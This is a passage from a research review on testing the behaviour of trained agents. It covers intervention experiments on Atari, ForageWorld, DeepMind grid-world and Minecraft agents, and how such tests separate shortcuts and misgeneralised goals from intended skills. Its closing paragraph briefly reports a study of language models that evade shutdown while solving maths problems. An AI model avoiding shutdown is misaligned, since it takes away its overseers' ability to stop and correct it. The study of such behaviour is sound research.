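The claimed planning range has also grown. The decoders predict 50 to 100 steps ahead, but in the 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that agents plan their returns to patches "up to hundreds of timesteps ahead". The choice model uses events from hundreds or thousands of steps earlier, but this is memory rather than planning, and the model places the choice only 50 steps before the meal. Training also gave little direct incentive for longer plans, because a reward 300 steps away counted for a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

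They also argue that planning may come in degrees, and that a small recurrent network may do a simple version of it mixed in with everything else it does. That could be true of insects as well. But the weaker the sense of "planning", the harder it is to distinguish from a good memory combined with sensible habits, and a claim about degrees still needs a measurement that would come out differently if the network did no planning.

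*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests for planning more strictly than the ForageWorld study does. It examines a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues first looked in the network for concepts that a planner would need, then examined how plans form in the agent's internal representations, and finally verified that the plans influence the agent's actions. The ForageWorld study has something like the first step. The last step, which requires intervening on the network's activity, distinguishes a plan from a forecast, because a network can contain a forecast of where the agent will go without that forecast affecting where it goes. Bush and colleagues report positive results at every step, which gives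 decent support to the general idea that model-free agents can learn to plan but doesn't establish whether the foragers do.

### Limits and later work

Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Craftax restricts the arena to 96 by 96 squares, so they can't say whether the results hold in larger ones. They also say they studied only agents trained with PPO, because logging behaviour and network activity together for other types of agent was too much work in this environment. In 2026 they wrote that the approach transfers readily to other recurrent architectures, which would relax this second limit somewhat.

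The third is the missing record of trees, rocks and lakes, which matters to the dispute over planning. An agent could return to a distant patch by recognising one landmark after another, without an internal map or a route worked out in advance. To rule this out, researchers would need to know which landmarks were in view at each turn.

Other groups have done little follow-up work so far. *Forager* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a much lighter testbed for agents that must keep learning while seeing only part of their world. Tang and colleagues point out that the ForageWorld result depended on privileged state information, presumably the true position that the simulator supplied during training, and on many copies of the environment running in parallel. An engineer who wants a robot to forage on its own can't count on either.

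*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies agents trained with DreamerV2, an algorithm that does build a world model. It compares their behaviour with the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology under which a forager should leave a patch once its rate of intake there falls to the average for the whole environment. The DreamerV2 agents came close to this optimum and foraged more like animals than model-free agents did on the same task. They also took more efficient routes between patches, which the researchers attribute to the world model's representation of distances. These findings don't contradict the ForageWorld results, since the two studies used different worlds and measures, and a model-free agent can forage competently without being the best forager. Running the same comparison in ForageWorld, which has a much fuller log,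 would help to show whether a world model also changes how agents explore a new arena and which patches they revisit.

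## Atari agents watched in deliberately altered games

Researchers who study Atari agents have more often edited the game, whereas the ForageWorld researchers mostly let their agents roam and then looked for explanations in the log. The Atari researchers start with a claim about how an agent plays, set up a position where that claim and its rivals predict different behaviour, and record what the agent does over many trials. These tests did not support several of the strategies that people had credited to Atari agents.

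### Sealed games

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs the original Atari 2600 games in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The agent receives the screen image and sends back joystick moves, and its reward comes from changes in the score. ALE became the standard benchmark for deep reinforcement learning in the 2010s. Success at these games seemed meaningful because people also improve at them with practice, and because nobody designed them with learning algorithms in mind.

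The emulated games were poorly suited to studying behaviour, though. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) points out that ALE offers only two views of a game: an image of 160 by 210 pixels, or the console's memory as 1,024 bits. Neither labels objects such as the ball or the third brick in the top row, and the games' source code isn't public. To remove one brick, a researcher would have to work out which bits represent it and change them without affecting anything else.

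Researchers could therefore watch an agent play but had no easy way to test what they thought they saw. The best-known case is Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall bounces between the bricks and the ceiling, clearing many bricks in a few seconds. Mnih and colleagues, whose 2015 article in *Nature* made Atari agents famous, suggested that a strong agent was learning to dig a tunnel through the wall. Later researchers wrote of agents entering a tunnelling mode. A video of the ball going through a tunnel is consistent with that account, but also with an agent that just keeps sending the ball to the same place until a hole appears.

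An agent's score doesn't show how it plays either. Tosch (2020), in *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation*, gives the example of two agents with perfect scores at Pong, one of which plays much as a person would while the other has found a way to win without moving.

### Rebuilding the games

Foley, Tosch and their colleagues responded with Toybox, a collection of their own versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar (a maze game similar to Pac-Man). A second article with the same short title, *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), describes how it works. Each game keeps one record of what is fixed at the start of an episode, such as the rules that enemies follow, and another of what can change from frame to frame, such as the position of the ball. A researcher can pause the game at any frame, export the second record as readable text, change an entry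 and resume play.

A rebuilt game might differ from the original in ways that matter to an agent. To check this, Tosch and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, using ten seeds for each, and ran every agent for 30 games. Agents scored about as well in Toybox as in ALE, and the algorithms ranked in roughly the same order. Space Invaders was an exception, because Toybox had only its first level. These results are decent evidence that the two versions are about equally hard, but weaker evidence that agents play them in the same way, for the reason Tosch's Pong example illustrates.

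Toybox is also fast. On a laptop, its Breakout ran at about 230,000 frames a second, compared with 52,000 for ALE, though both ran slower through the usual Python interface. Speed matters because testing a single claim can take thousands of trials.

### Testing the tunnel claim

Foley and colleagues tested the tunnelling claim on two agents they had trained with a version of PPO, the algorithm used to train the ForageWorld agents. One averaged 407 points after 10 million training steps. After 50 million steps, the other averaged 777, which is 90% of the 864 points available over the game's two levels.

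They first used the claim to predict that an agent that exploits tunnels should quickly finish a nearly complete one, wherever it is. To test this, their program kept one brick in a column, removed all the other bricks in that column and left the rest of the wall intact. It repeated this for every brick in the wall. The agent faced each position 30 times, because both its choices and the game involve some chance, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play each time. Breakout's wall has six rows of 18 bricks, so this comes to 3,240 trials per agent.

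The researchers measured the median number of time steps before the chosen brick disappeared, which ranged from 17 to 400. The agent with more training cleared one column in the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left slightly more slowly. The remaining bricks all took about the same time. The agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right-hand side. When the researchers watched the games, they saw both agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. They rejected the claim and concluded that their agents were good at making only one specific tunnel.

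The result is clear enough for these two agents, but it doesn't show why they failed. To exploit a tunnel, an agent must both tend to aim for it and be able to hit it. In a separate test, Foley and colleagues left a single brick on an otherwise empty board, and the agents were slow to hit it in many locations. So perhaps they couldn't aim well enough to finish most tunnels, whether or not a half-built tunnel affected their play. One way to test whether an agent responds to a nearly finished tunnel would be to time how long it takes to hit the same brick when the rest of the column is still there.

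The test shows that an agent can score 90% of the maximum at Breakout without any general ability to exploit tunnels, so a high score and a striking video are not good evidence of that ability. It does not refute what Mnih and colleagues wrote about their own agent, which had learned with a different algorithm.

### Launch angles, chasing enemies and missing shields

The agents did better in another Breakout test. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at 5-degree intervals around the full circle, although training episodes had begun with only a few launch angles. Horizontal launches scored nothing because Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounces from side to side forever. From the other angles, the agent with more training cleared the level in at least one of its 30 trials. Its results varied a lot, and some near-vertical launches ended in a stalemate, with the ball going straight up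 and down between the centre of the paddle and the centre of the board. Still, the agent could generally return balls from unfamiliar launches, which supports the claim that it had learned to hit the ball rather than memorised an opening. The support is modest, because the agent had probably met many of these angles during rallies in training.

In Amidar, the player runs along the lines of a grid and scores by covering new segments while five enemies patrol. An agent that survives for a long time seems to have learned to avoid enemies. Tosch and colleagues planned to test this by moving the enemies closer, but found that each enemy in the original game apparently follows a fixed timetable of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to its next scheduled position, so they had to change the enemies' movement rule as well as their positions. They tried three new rules: bouncing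 in a diagonal pattern, turning randomly at junctions, and turning to chase the player on sight.

When enemies began the game crowded around the player, one agent did surprisingly well. The recording showed that it was pressing the jump button at the start, which lets the player pass enemies. With jumping disabled, the player died quickly under all three new rules for the enemies, but not under their familiar timetable. Tosch and colleagues conclude that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. This finding is more instructive than a drop in score would have been, because exposing the habit required changing both the enemies and the jump button.

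Tosch and colleagues tested whether agents playing Space Invaders use the three shields that protect the player from alien fire. If they do, removing two shields should make them spend more time under the third. The researchers logged the player's horizontal position and found no change in where it spent its time, even with no shields. However, they report that random button-pressing does fairly well in their version of the game. An agent that can do without shields has little reason to learn to use them, so the result may be due to the game being easy as much as to the agent's limitations.

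### Shared agents

These studies need trained agents, and training them takes a lot of computing. The Atari Zoo, which Such, Madhavan and colleagues released in 2019, was an early attempt to let researchers share trained agents. It collected agents trained with several algorithms across the standard Atari games, along with code for loading them, visualising their networks and comparing them. Researchers without much computing power could now study many agents, and different researchers could study the same one. The Zoo did not provide editable games, so on its own it made observation much easier but did little for experiments like those in Toybox.

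### Making the original games easier

*HackAtari* (2024) first described HackAtari, a tool that alters the original games in the emulator. Its developers found the memory cells that hold particular quantities and overwrote them during play, work that Toybox's developers had avoided. By 2025 they had more than 224 variations of more than 33 games, compared with Toybox's three games. The developers can change only what they have located in memory.

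Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used altered Atari games to address a weakness in earlier tests. If a change makes a game harder, a drop in the agent's score may only reflect the added difficulty. They therefore mostly chose changes that should leave the game as easy for a person as before, or make it easier.

| Game | What the player normally does | Change |
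|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Gets a chicken across a busy road | All cars stand still |
| Frostbite | Jumps between moving blocks of ice | The blocks are aligned and still |
| Kangaroo | Climbs to a joey past monkeys and falling coconuts | No monkeys or coconuts |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Clears a maze of dots while ghosts chase | A different maze |
| Space Invaders | Shoots aliens from behind shields | The shields move one or three pixels to the right |
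| Pong | Rallies against a computer opponent | The opponent stays still while the ball approaches the player |

Five of the tested algorithms work from pixels: DQN, C51 and i-DQN, which learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and PPO and IMPALA, which adjust the policy more directly. The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects, including SCoBots, whose decisions follow readable rules. Every agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and most came from public collections. During training, the emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one, which makes it hard to succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

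To combine games with very different scoring, Blüml and colleagues used a human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play's score}}{\text{expert human's score} - \text{random play's score}}$$

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and an expert gets 1. If random play earns 200 points and an expert earns 1,200, an agent with 1,000 points has a normalised score of 0.8. The results were then summarised by their interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest, so one game with a very high score can't dominate the average.

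Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent scored significantly lower than on the originals. SCoBots' scores fell least, by 20% overall. IMPALA's scores also fell but stayed above the expert level on average, which is hard to square with the article's title. A footnote in the article defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to this kind of simplification, which makes the claim much narrower than the title suggests. IMPALA had a larger network than the other pixel-based agents, and SCoBots had a different kind of input. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the design of the agent matters more for adapting than the learning algorithm does. None of these agents builds a world model, so whether one would help is untested here.

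For comparison, 128 people played online. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 recorded minutes, then played one altered version for another 15. People kept up their performance on many of the changes and adapted far better than the agents. The direction of this result is believable, since people should have little trouble crossing a road of parked cars. But the comparison favours people. The researchers picked 15 changes on which most agents had done badly, so these aren't a fair sample of all possible changes. People also always played the altered version last and kept learning as they played, while the agents' weights were fixed. On the other hand, the agents had far more practice, with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

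Some of the changes remove ways to score. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, and the easy version has no monkeys. Blüml and colleagues measured random play separately in each altered game but took the expert scores from earlier work on the original games. An agent that played the easy version perfectly might therefore appear to have got worse. For a game like this, it would be better to record whether the kangaroo reaches her joey.

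### The Pong shortcut

Pong shows how an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent, and both methods work as long as the opponent behaves normally.

In Pong, HackAtari reads the memory cell for the ball's horizontal speed and, while the ball is travelling towards the agent, freezes the opponent's paddle by repeatedly resetting its vertical position to the previous value. The ball moves exactly as before, so someone watching only the ball would hardly notice the change. Agents that had mastered Pong did worse in this version, and earlier work had found the same when the opponent was hidden.

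Researchers could easily have missed this if they had looked only inside the network. Maps of which parts of the screen most influence a PPO agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent follows the ball.

The shortcut is the most likely explanation, but a lower score alone doesn't prove it. A frozen paddle is also unfamiliar, so it might disrupt the network even if the agent normally tracks the ball. One could test this by displaying the opponent's paddle a fixed distance too high. If the agent relies on that paddle, its own should also end up too high, whereas general disruption would produce errors in both directions.

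### Positions that could never occur

A natural objection to all these experiments is that they put a trained agent in positions that could never come up in the play it learned from. Failure there might reveal little about how the agent normally plays, just as a driver's trouble on a road with the lane markings removed might reveal little about how they usually drive.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a useful way to think about this. Let $S$ be all the states for which the rules of the game determine what happens next. This excludes random patterns of pixels, which no one would expect an agent to handle. On-policy states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those that the agent encounters with more than some tiny probability when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Reachable states are those that some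 policy would encounter, even if this agent's doesn't. The rest follow by subtraction:

$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

A researcher can produce off-policy states, $S_{\text{off}}$, by letting a person or another agent play for a while before the agent under study takes over, but must edit the game to produce unreachable states.

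The tunnel test includes both reachable and unreachable positions. If only the top brick of a column remains, a player could have knocked out the five below it. But if only a lower brick remains and every other column is intact, no sequence of moves could have produced the board, because the ball couldn't have got above the wall. Five-sixths of the tunnel positions were therefore unreachable. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because agents that could exploit tunnels anywhere should also have quickly cleared top-row bricks in every column, and the tested agents didn't.

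Witty and colleagues studied unreachable states in an editable version of Amidar. In one example, filling in a single line segment before the game began, which leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level, cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. In the worst conditions, the agent mostly stood still and often failed to cover even one segment before the episode ended.

They also partly answered the objection by training a new agent on the altered game for each kind of change, to see how much reward was available.

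| Change before play begins | Reward of an agent trained on the change, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Player starts in a random free place | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

In the first four rows, the same kind of network could learn to do well, so the changes hadn't made the game very hard. The last row is puzzling because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Perhaps training went wrong, but whatever the reason, this comparison can't show that the original agent should have coped without those enemies.

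Whether it matters that an agent plays poorly in an altered game it never trained on depends on the claim being made about the agent. If the claim is only that it plays Amidar well from the usual start, unreachable states are irrelevant. Foley and colleagues similarly accept that it is reasonable for an agent to fit its training environment closely if it will never be used anywhere else. But "it avoids enemies" and "it follows the ball" are claims about what the behaviour depends on. They imply that the agent will carry on much as before when something else changes, and an edited state can test this whether or not it could arise in play.

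Unreachable states are also useful to outsiders, who often have a trained agent but no record of its training. They can't tell which off-policy states the agent came across while exploring, but they can be sure an unreachable state is new to it.

The reply is weaker when the researcher changes the rules instead of the position. Stopping the cars in Freeway or giving Amidar's enemies a new way of moving changes what happens next, and Witty and colleagues would classify that as transfer to a different task. A collapse in score then shows that the agent doesn't transfer, but the best action may have changed along with the rules. Pong is a cleaner case because the ball's flight and the right way to return it stay the same.

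Narrow training also partly explains poor performance in unreachable states. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, the agent earned almost twice as much reward in every unreachable condition, although it had still never seen those states. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern in agents that learn from a store of past experience. Agents with a more varied store did better from 40 unfamiliar but reachable starting states, and also from 40 that were unreachable because the layout was new. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests this happens because an agent that has learned what to do in more of the reachable states has fewer chances to rely on a coincidence that holds only in training. If so, an edited state can reveal a dependence that was already present in ordinary play but did no harm there.

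## Experiments that separate rival explanations of the same behaviour

The Atari researchers used edits to show that their agents relied on coincidences, but they chose each edit to suit one claim or one game. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tried to turn this kind of test into a general method. They picked six questions a researcher might ask about a trained agent and built a small grid world for each. Observation alone can't answer three of the questions and part of a fourth, though they argue that it can't answer any of the six.

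The researchers treat each agent as a black box, changing what happens to it without looking inside its network. Their simulator lets them pause, alter and resume an episode.

### Seeing a condition and setting it

Déletang and colleagues tested whether an agent goes where the reward is or follows something else. They used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either sand or grass. Agent A trained only in mazes where sand meant the pill was on the left and grass meant it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes that keep A's pairing, both agents reach the pill almost every time, so either could be following the pill or the floor.

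A causal diagram sets out the problem, with a letter for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects:

$$F \leftarrow C \rightarrow R, \qquad F \rightarrow T, \qquad R \rightarrow T$$

$F$ is the floor, $R$ the side with the reward and $T$ the side where the agent ends up. $C$ is the rule that generates the mazes. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables change together, so their effects are hard to separate. The two arrows into $T$ are hypotheses, and the researcher wants to know which of them are needed to explain this agent's behaviour.

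In this invented example, a researcher records 1,000 episodes of an agent like A, then runs another 1,000 in which a coin toss decides which side the pill is on, regardless of the floor.

| Floor | Pill | Recorded episodes | Agent went left | Coin-toss episodes | Agent went left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | Left | 500 | 490 | 250 | 245 |
| Grass | Right | 500 | 10 | 250 | 5 |
| Sand | Right | 0 | – | 250 | 240 |
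| Grass | Left | 0 | – | 250 | 10 |

In the recordings, the agent went left in 98% of episodes with the pill on the left and 2% of those with it on the right. The figures for sand and grass are also 98% and 2%, because they come from the same episodes. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would still lack two of the four combinations of pill side and floor. In the coin-toss episodes, the agent followed the floor. It went left 97% of the time on sand and 3% on grass, but 51% of the time with the pill on the left (255 of 500) and 49% with it on the right.

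Statisticians write the first kind of figure as $P(T=\text{left} \mid R=\text{left}) = 0.98$. Here the researcher only observes, picking out the episodes in which the pill happened to be on the left. They write the second kind as $P(T=\text{left} \mid do(R=\text{left})) = 0.51$, where "do" means that the researcher set the pill's side. Setting it deletes the arrow from $C$ to $R$, because the maze generator no longer determines where the pill goes.

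Sometimes a researcher can calculate the second figure without setting anything. If the floor is the only thing that confounds the pill's side with the agent's choice, the adjustment formula gives

$$P(T \mid do(R=\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T \mid F=f, R=\text{left})\,P(F=f).$$

With the coin-toss rates, this is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.51. But the 0.04 comes from episodes with a grass floor and a pill on the left, and the original recordings contain no such episodes.

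The real agents gave clear results. The values are estimated probabilities of ending on the side named, based on 1,000 episodes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researcher sets the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researcher sets the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |

So A follows the floor and B follows the pill. The results pair grass with left, while the description of A's training pairs it with right, but the labels were probably swapped somewhere, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The recurring 0.996 may reflect a perfect record. The researchers began with a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, so the estimate for an agent that succeeds in all of 250 episodes is about 0.996.

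Moving the pill showed that A doesn't follow it, but not what A follows instead. Déletang and colleagues admit that they spotted the floor easily because it was in plain view, and that identifying a confounder can be much harder than discovering that one exists. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot, trained on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, that had to pull a book from a shelf. It should have pulled upwards when another book lay on top, but a white background often made it pull sideways, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A classifier trained to tell successful recordings from failed ones appeared to point to the stacked book as the cause. A method for finding the demonstrations that caused the failures identified those with a white background, and rebalancing the training data raised the success rate to 84%.

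### Questions that needed a push

Another maze tests whether an agent remembers a cue or uses its own position as a reminder. A patch of sand or grass at the start indicates which arm holds the reward, but the agent sees only adjacent squares, so it can't see the patch when it has to turn. Two agents, one with recurrent memory and one without, both choose the correct arm at least 97% of the time, and both walk up the wide corridor on the side of that arm. An agent that behaves this way might be storing the cue in its network, or it might be keeping to the side where it already is.

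Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory crossed back and reached the correct arm in nearly every episode. The agent without memory reached it in 11% of episodes after one cue and 0.4% after the other. Inspecting the networks would have shown that the second agent couldn't remember the cue, but not whether the recurrent agent relied on memory, since a network with memory can still learn to steer by the wall. The push shows that the recurrent agent can find the correct arm without using the wall, although it may use both memory and the wall when it isn't pushed.

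In the mimic world, a red and a blue agent each step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random, and the other tries to copy it but picks a random action 10% of the time. An observer can't tell from recordings which agent is copying, because the recordings show only how often each pair of moves occurs, and those frequencies are the same either way.

The researchers forced the red agent left and watched the blue one. If blue leads, it ignores the push and goes left half the time. If red leads, blue goes left about 90% of the time. If both explanations start out equally likely, blue going left lowers the probability that blue leads to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and blue going right raises it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The reported values are 0.361 and 0.823. One push is weak evidence, but if blue copied red on five pushes in a row, the probability that red leads would rise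 to about 95%.

In the key-door world, the agent's own choices produce confounding. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs a key to open it. Agent A was trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Both nearly always get the reward. The question is whether the door's state affects the reward through the agent's decision to fetch the key.

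The researchers had to intervene to show that the key helps agent A reach the reward. When they controlled whether A got the key, it reached the reward 97.9% of the time with the key and 49.7% without it. In recordings made without this intervention, A reached the reward in 97.4% of episodes when it had picked up the key and 98.9% when it hadn't. These rates are similar because A tends to leave the key when the door is open and it doesn't need it.

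To measure the whole pathway from door to key to reward, Déletang and colleagues chained the two effects together. With $D$ for the door's state and $K$ for whether the agent takes the key,

$$f(d) = \sum_k P(\text{reward} \mid do(K=k))\,P(K=k \mid do(D=d)).$$

With the door set open, A fetched the key in 51.3% of episodes, so $f(\text{open})$ = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744. With the door set closed, A almost always fetched it, and $f(\text{closed})$ = 0.978. The difference is 0.234 for A and about 0.001 for B, which fetches the key whatever the door looks like. The 0.744 is the success rate A would have if it treated the key as it does when the door is open, while the actual door was open or closed at random. A's success rate when the door is actually open is 99.5%.

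### Questions that varied recordings could answer

The other half of the key-door question didn't need an intervention, because the environment already opened or closed the door at random. No third factor could therefore explain a correlation between the door's state and the agent's interest in the key. Comparing recorded episodes with open and closed doors should give the same answer as setting the door deliberately. The recordings would also correct the description of A as seeming to take the key only when the door is closed, since A takes it about half the time when the door is open.

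Déletang and colleagues tested how well two agents generalised in a square room. Agent A had trained with rewards anywhere in the room, and agent B with rewards only in the southern part. Both look competent if every test reward is in the south. When the researchers moved the reward around the room, A collected it about 99% of the time everywhere, while B managed 99% in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. They suggest that B gets worse with distance from the south, but that doesn't explain the gap of 20 percentage points between west and east. In their causal diagram, no arrow points to the reward's location, so seeing a reward in the north is equivalent to setting it there. Tests with rewards only in the south therefore missed the difference between the agents because they covered too little of the room, not because of confounding.

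The remaining question is about a single past event. An unknown agent enters the one room whose gate is open, finds a red and a green pill, and takes the red one. We want to know what it would have done if the other gate had opened. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places such counterfactual questions on the highest of three levels, above questions about seeing and doing. With a simulator, one could rerun the episode with the other gate open. Déletang and colleagues deliberately ruled this out, to represent cases such as a robot in the real world or a company's private system.

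Instead they trained two other agents, one to collect red pills and one to collect green, and assumed that the stranger was equally likely to be either type. If the stranger takes one red pill, it is a red-seeker with probability 0.996. A red-seeker takes red with probability 0.996 and a green-seeker does so with probability 0.004, so the chance that the stranger takes red behind the other gate is 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004, or 0.992.

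This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that there are only two types of agent. An agent that takes red in one room and green in the other fits the recording just as well, but the calculation gives it a probability of zero. The researchers concede that such counterfactuals can't be checked empirically and mean little without a suitable population for comparison. This use case is also odd evidence that observation isn't enough, since nobody manipulated the unknown agent.

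### The villager under the leaves

A researcher can list the rival explanations in a world with a handful of variables, but this is much harder in richer worlds. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT (Video PreTraining), an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials in a world made of blocks. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe. It begins an episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

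Jucys and colleagues found that VPT sometimes attacks a villager, one of the game's human characters, who is standing under leaves. They knew that vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features, so they deliberately looked for a scene in which VPT would mistake something else for a tree. They first found villagers who happened to be standing under leaves in a village. VPT attacked some of them but stopped when they ran off.

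Jucys and colleagues then staged the scene by replacing the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, leaving leaves and logs overhead, and putting four invisible barriers around the villager to stop it moving. VPT usually attacked the villager, and in roughly 30% of episodes punched it to death, which takes about 20 punches. They conclude that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk.

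VPT plausibly mistook the villager for a tree, but other explanations fit. The scene contained real logs, and VPT may have been heading for those and punched whatever was in the way. In one recording it hit the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. It also punches the air while running around, so it can attack without mistaking anything for a tree. The researchers report no episodes with the villager held still in the open, with the logs removed, or with clothes of another colour. Their summary mentions brown clothes and green leaves, but the experiment doesn't show that either colour matters.

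A fuller design would add or remove the leaves, the logs and the brown clothes independently, which makes eight scenes. Comparing them would show which features raise the rate of attacks and whether they do so only in combination. At about 15 minutes of processor time per episode, running 100 episodes of each scene would take 200 hours on one processor, or roughly a day on eight.

The researchers also looked inside the network. They replayed a 300-frame attack and, for each frame, switched off 8,192 outputs of the network's attention layers one at a time. These layers control how much the network draws on each recent frame. Switching off a single output made a difference only when VPT's probability of attacking wasn't already near 0% or 100%, so the experiment didn't identify a component responsible for the mistake. An image of the activity in one visual layer showed no clear boundary between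 villager and tree, which fits the proposed mistake but could have other causes.

The evidence is mixed on whether VPT was treating the villager as a source of wood. In one episode, it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, which suggests that it was. But when the researchers blocked every attack to which VPT assigned a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone and still chopped a real tree. Its probability of attacking is often above 99.99% when it faces a tree, so the network seems to respond somewhat differently to the two. This was a preliminary trial, and the restriction also left VPT stuck when it later tried to dig.

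In another experiment, the researchers took the difference between the network's activity in front of a tree and in an empty field, multiplied it by three and added it during play. VPT then punched even with nothing in front of it. Subtracting the difference stopped VPT from punching a tree right in front of it, so this activity can control attacking. Finding the same activity when VPT faces a villager under leaves would connect it to the villager, but the researchers don't report checking for this.

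Because VPT chooses its actions partly at random, a single episode can mislead. In the first episode of another experiment, the agent received enough logs to build a crafting table, picked them up in its inventory, dropped them and went to find a tree. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. They describe their behavioural tests as anecdotes and compare themselves to a biology laboratory "with a single rat", since all the results come from one trained network. Staging the scene established that this agent will often kill a villager placed in it, but the explanation for why it does so remains a good hypothesis.

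### When recordings are enough

Recordings can support causal conclusions when they contain enough variation. Suppose that in the invented maze example the usual pairing had failed by accident in 40 of the 1,000 recorded episodes, 20 with sand and a pill on the right and 20 with grass and a pill on the left. Suppose also that the agent went left in 470 of the 480 episodes with sand and a left-hand pill, but in only one of the 20 with grass and a left-hand pill. The agent would still appear to follow the pill, because it went left in 471 of the 500 episodes with the pill on the left, or 94%. The adjustment formula gives 0.979 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 51%. The 20 episodes with grass and a left-hand pill would therefore have been enough to expose the habit without changing the maze.

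This works only if the exceptions are otherwise like the rest. If the pairing failed only in dark mazes, for example, darkness might explain the difference. A biologist can rarely be sure of having recorded every such factor, since an animal's hormones or an unseen rival may be involved. This is easier with trained agents. As Déletang and colleagues explain, an agent's action depends only on its memory and random numbers, and its memory depends only on earlier memory, observations and random numbers. If the log holds every observation from the start of the episode, an unrecorded feature of the world can have influenced the action only through those observations.

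Even with a complete log, the researcher must decide which features of the observations to compare. A screen image contains thousands of pixels, and a feature nobody considered can confound the ones being compared. A complete log can also leave rows of a table empty. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data without further assumptions don't fully determine the answers to questions about interventions. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that observation can sometimes reveal part of the causal structure, which is more careful than the claim in their abstract.

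An environment avoids much of this trouble if its generator sets each feature independently at random. This applies to features the generator sets, such as the door's state, but not to those the agent later influences, such as whether the agent is holding the key.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to training as well as testing. They trained 108 maze agents, each with a different training history, to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Twelve trained on a single object, and the other 96 were copies of these that then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For example, an agent trained on a red cross might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross.

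Shape generally mattered more than colour. A preference learned in the first stage often persisted through the second, even when the second object didn't share the preferred feature. Because the researchers chose the training histories, they can attribute differences between groups of agents to training, which they couldn't do from recordings of a finished agent. But they trained only one agent per history, so the result for any one history may partly reflect that agent's random seed.

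Brown and Young also counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. Without that count, an agent that got lost could appear to have rejected an object. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the same ambiguity by checking that agents perform well when the intended goal and a substitute coincide, and that they pursue the substitute when the two differ. This check would have made several of the Atari results easier to interpret.

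Language-model agents pose the same problem with more variables. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents rewarded only for their final answers learn to associate incidental cues with particular tools, much as agent A associated the floor with a direction. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why some models evade a shutdown. In the test, a model works through maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. A model that avoids asking may be trying to preserve itself or to finish its task under unclear instructions.

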